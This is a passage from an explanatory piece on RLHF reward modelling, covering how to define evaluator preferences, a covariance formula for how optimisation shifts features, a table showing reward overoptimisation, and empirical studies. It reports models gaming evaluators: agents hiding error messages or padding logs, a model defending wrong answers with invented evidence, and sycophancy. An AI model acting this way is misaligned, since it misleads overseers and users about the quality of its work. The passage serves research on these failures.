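One reply is that a reward model doesn't have to recover a preference that evaluators already had. The developer can define the target as whatever evaluators would choose under stated conditions, such as no time limit, access to every source and knowledge of which citations are false. Wen and colleagues do this when they describe the true reward as what a group of expert evaluators without time limits would typically establish.

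This works well for the false citation, because the relevant fact is the same however anyone presents it, but less well for a question such as how cautious advice about coffee should be. Suppose 70% of evaluators choose B after reading about the risks and then the benefits, but only 44% do after reading the same facts in the opposite order. Both groups are fully informed. A developer could randomise the order and get 57%, but that figure would depend on the decision to give both orders equal weight.

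The stated condition therefore has to cover how evaluators receive the facts as well as which facts they receive, and it has to define the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal that they are interpreting the criterion differently.

### How optimisation changes unnoticed features

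A feature that evaluators never notice can still change when a developer trains a language model to score highly. In the standard theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{t\,r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the learned reward, and $t$ is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the penalty falls. Differentiating the average of any feature $h$ gives

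$$\frac{d\,E[h]}{dt}=\operatorname{Cov}(h,\,r).$$

Optimisation raises the average of $h$ if $h$ tends to be higher in responses with a high learned reward, and lowers it if $h$ tends to be lower in those responses. In the example with $v$ and $h$, if the original model gives the two responses equally often, the covariance is −0.25, so training lowers $h$ even though no evaluator voted against it. If $h$ were independent of $v$, its average would stay the same.

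*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to responses that endorse a user's views. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsement and the learned reward in the original model.

The covariance can also change sign during training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

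| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and the rest to an irrelevant quality that the bad output has in abundance. In the original model, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, because the bad output is so rare. Applying the formula at increasing strengths gives these results:

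| Strength $t$ | Chance of the bad output | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Stronger optimisation then replaces those good outputs with bad ones, even though the learned reward keeps rising.

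Lang and colleagues prove that training can go wrong in two ways when evaluators see only part of what happened. They assume that the same events always produce the same observation. If the behaviour that looks best to evaluators isn't the best, it must make them overestimate its value more often or by a larger amount than the best behaviour does, or it must sacrifice some real value to stop them from underestimating it. An agent does the first when it hides error messages, and the second when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove it did the work.

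Later in 2024, Wen and colleagues reported a similar effect with human evaluators. They trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on judgements from people who had no time limit. When they optimised a language model against the second, time-limited evaluators accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, again with almost no gain in accuracy. The language model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. More careful labelling didn't prevent the problem in this case, though the language model was small and is now old.

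Wu tested a simpler form of optimisation, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. After Wu reversed half the training labels at random, the selected responses were no better than randomly chosen ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores the corrupted model gave its selections rose as the number of candidates grew. This is bound to happen even if the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

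*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, notes that as optimisation raises a learned reward, what developers want can improve, stagnate or decline. It recommends measuring the difference between the two. The measurement has to use information that the original comparisons lacked. Wu's standard of quality was a reward model trained on ordinary votes, so it could detect the damage from reversed labels but not a flaw that the original voters had all missed.
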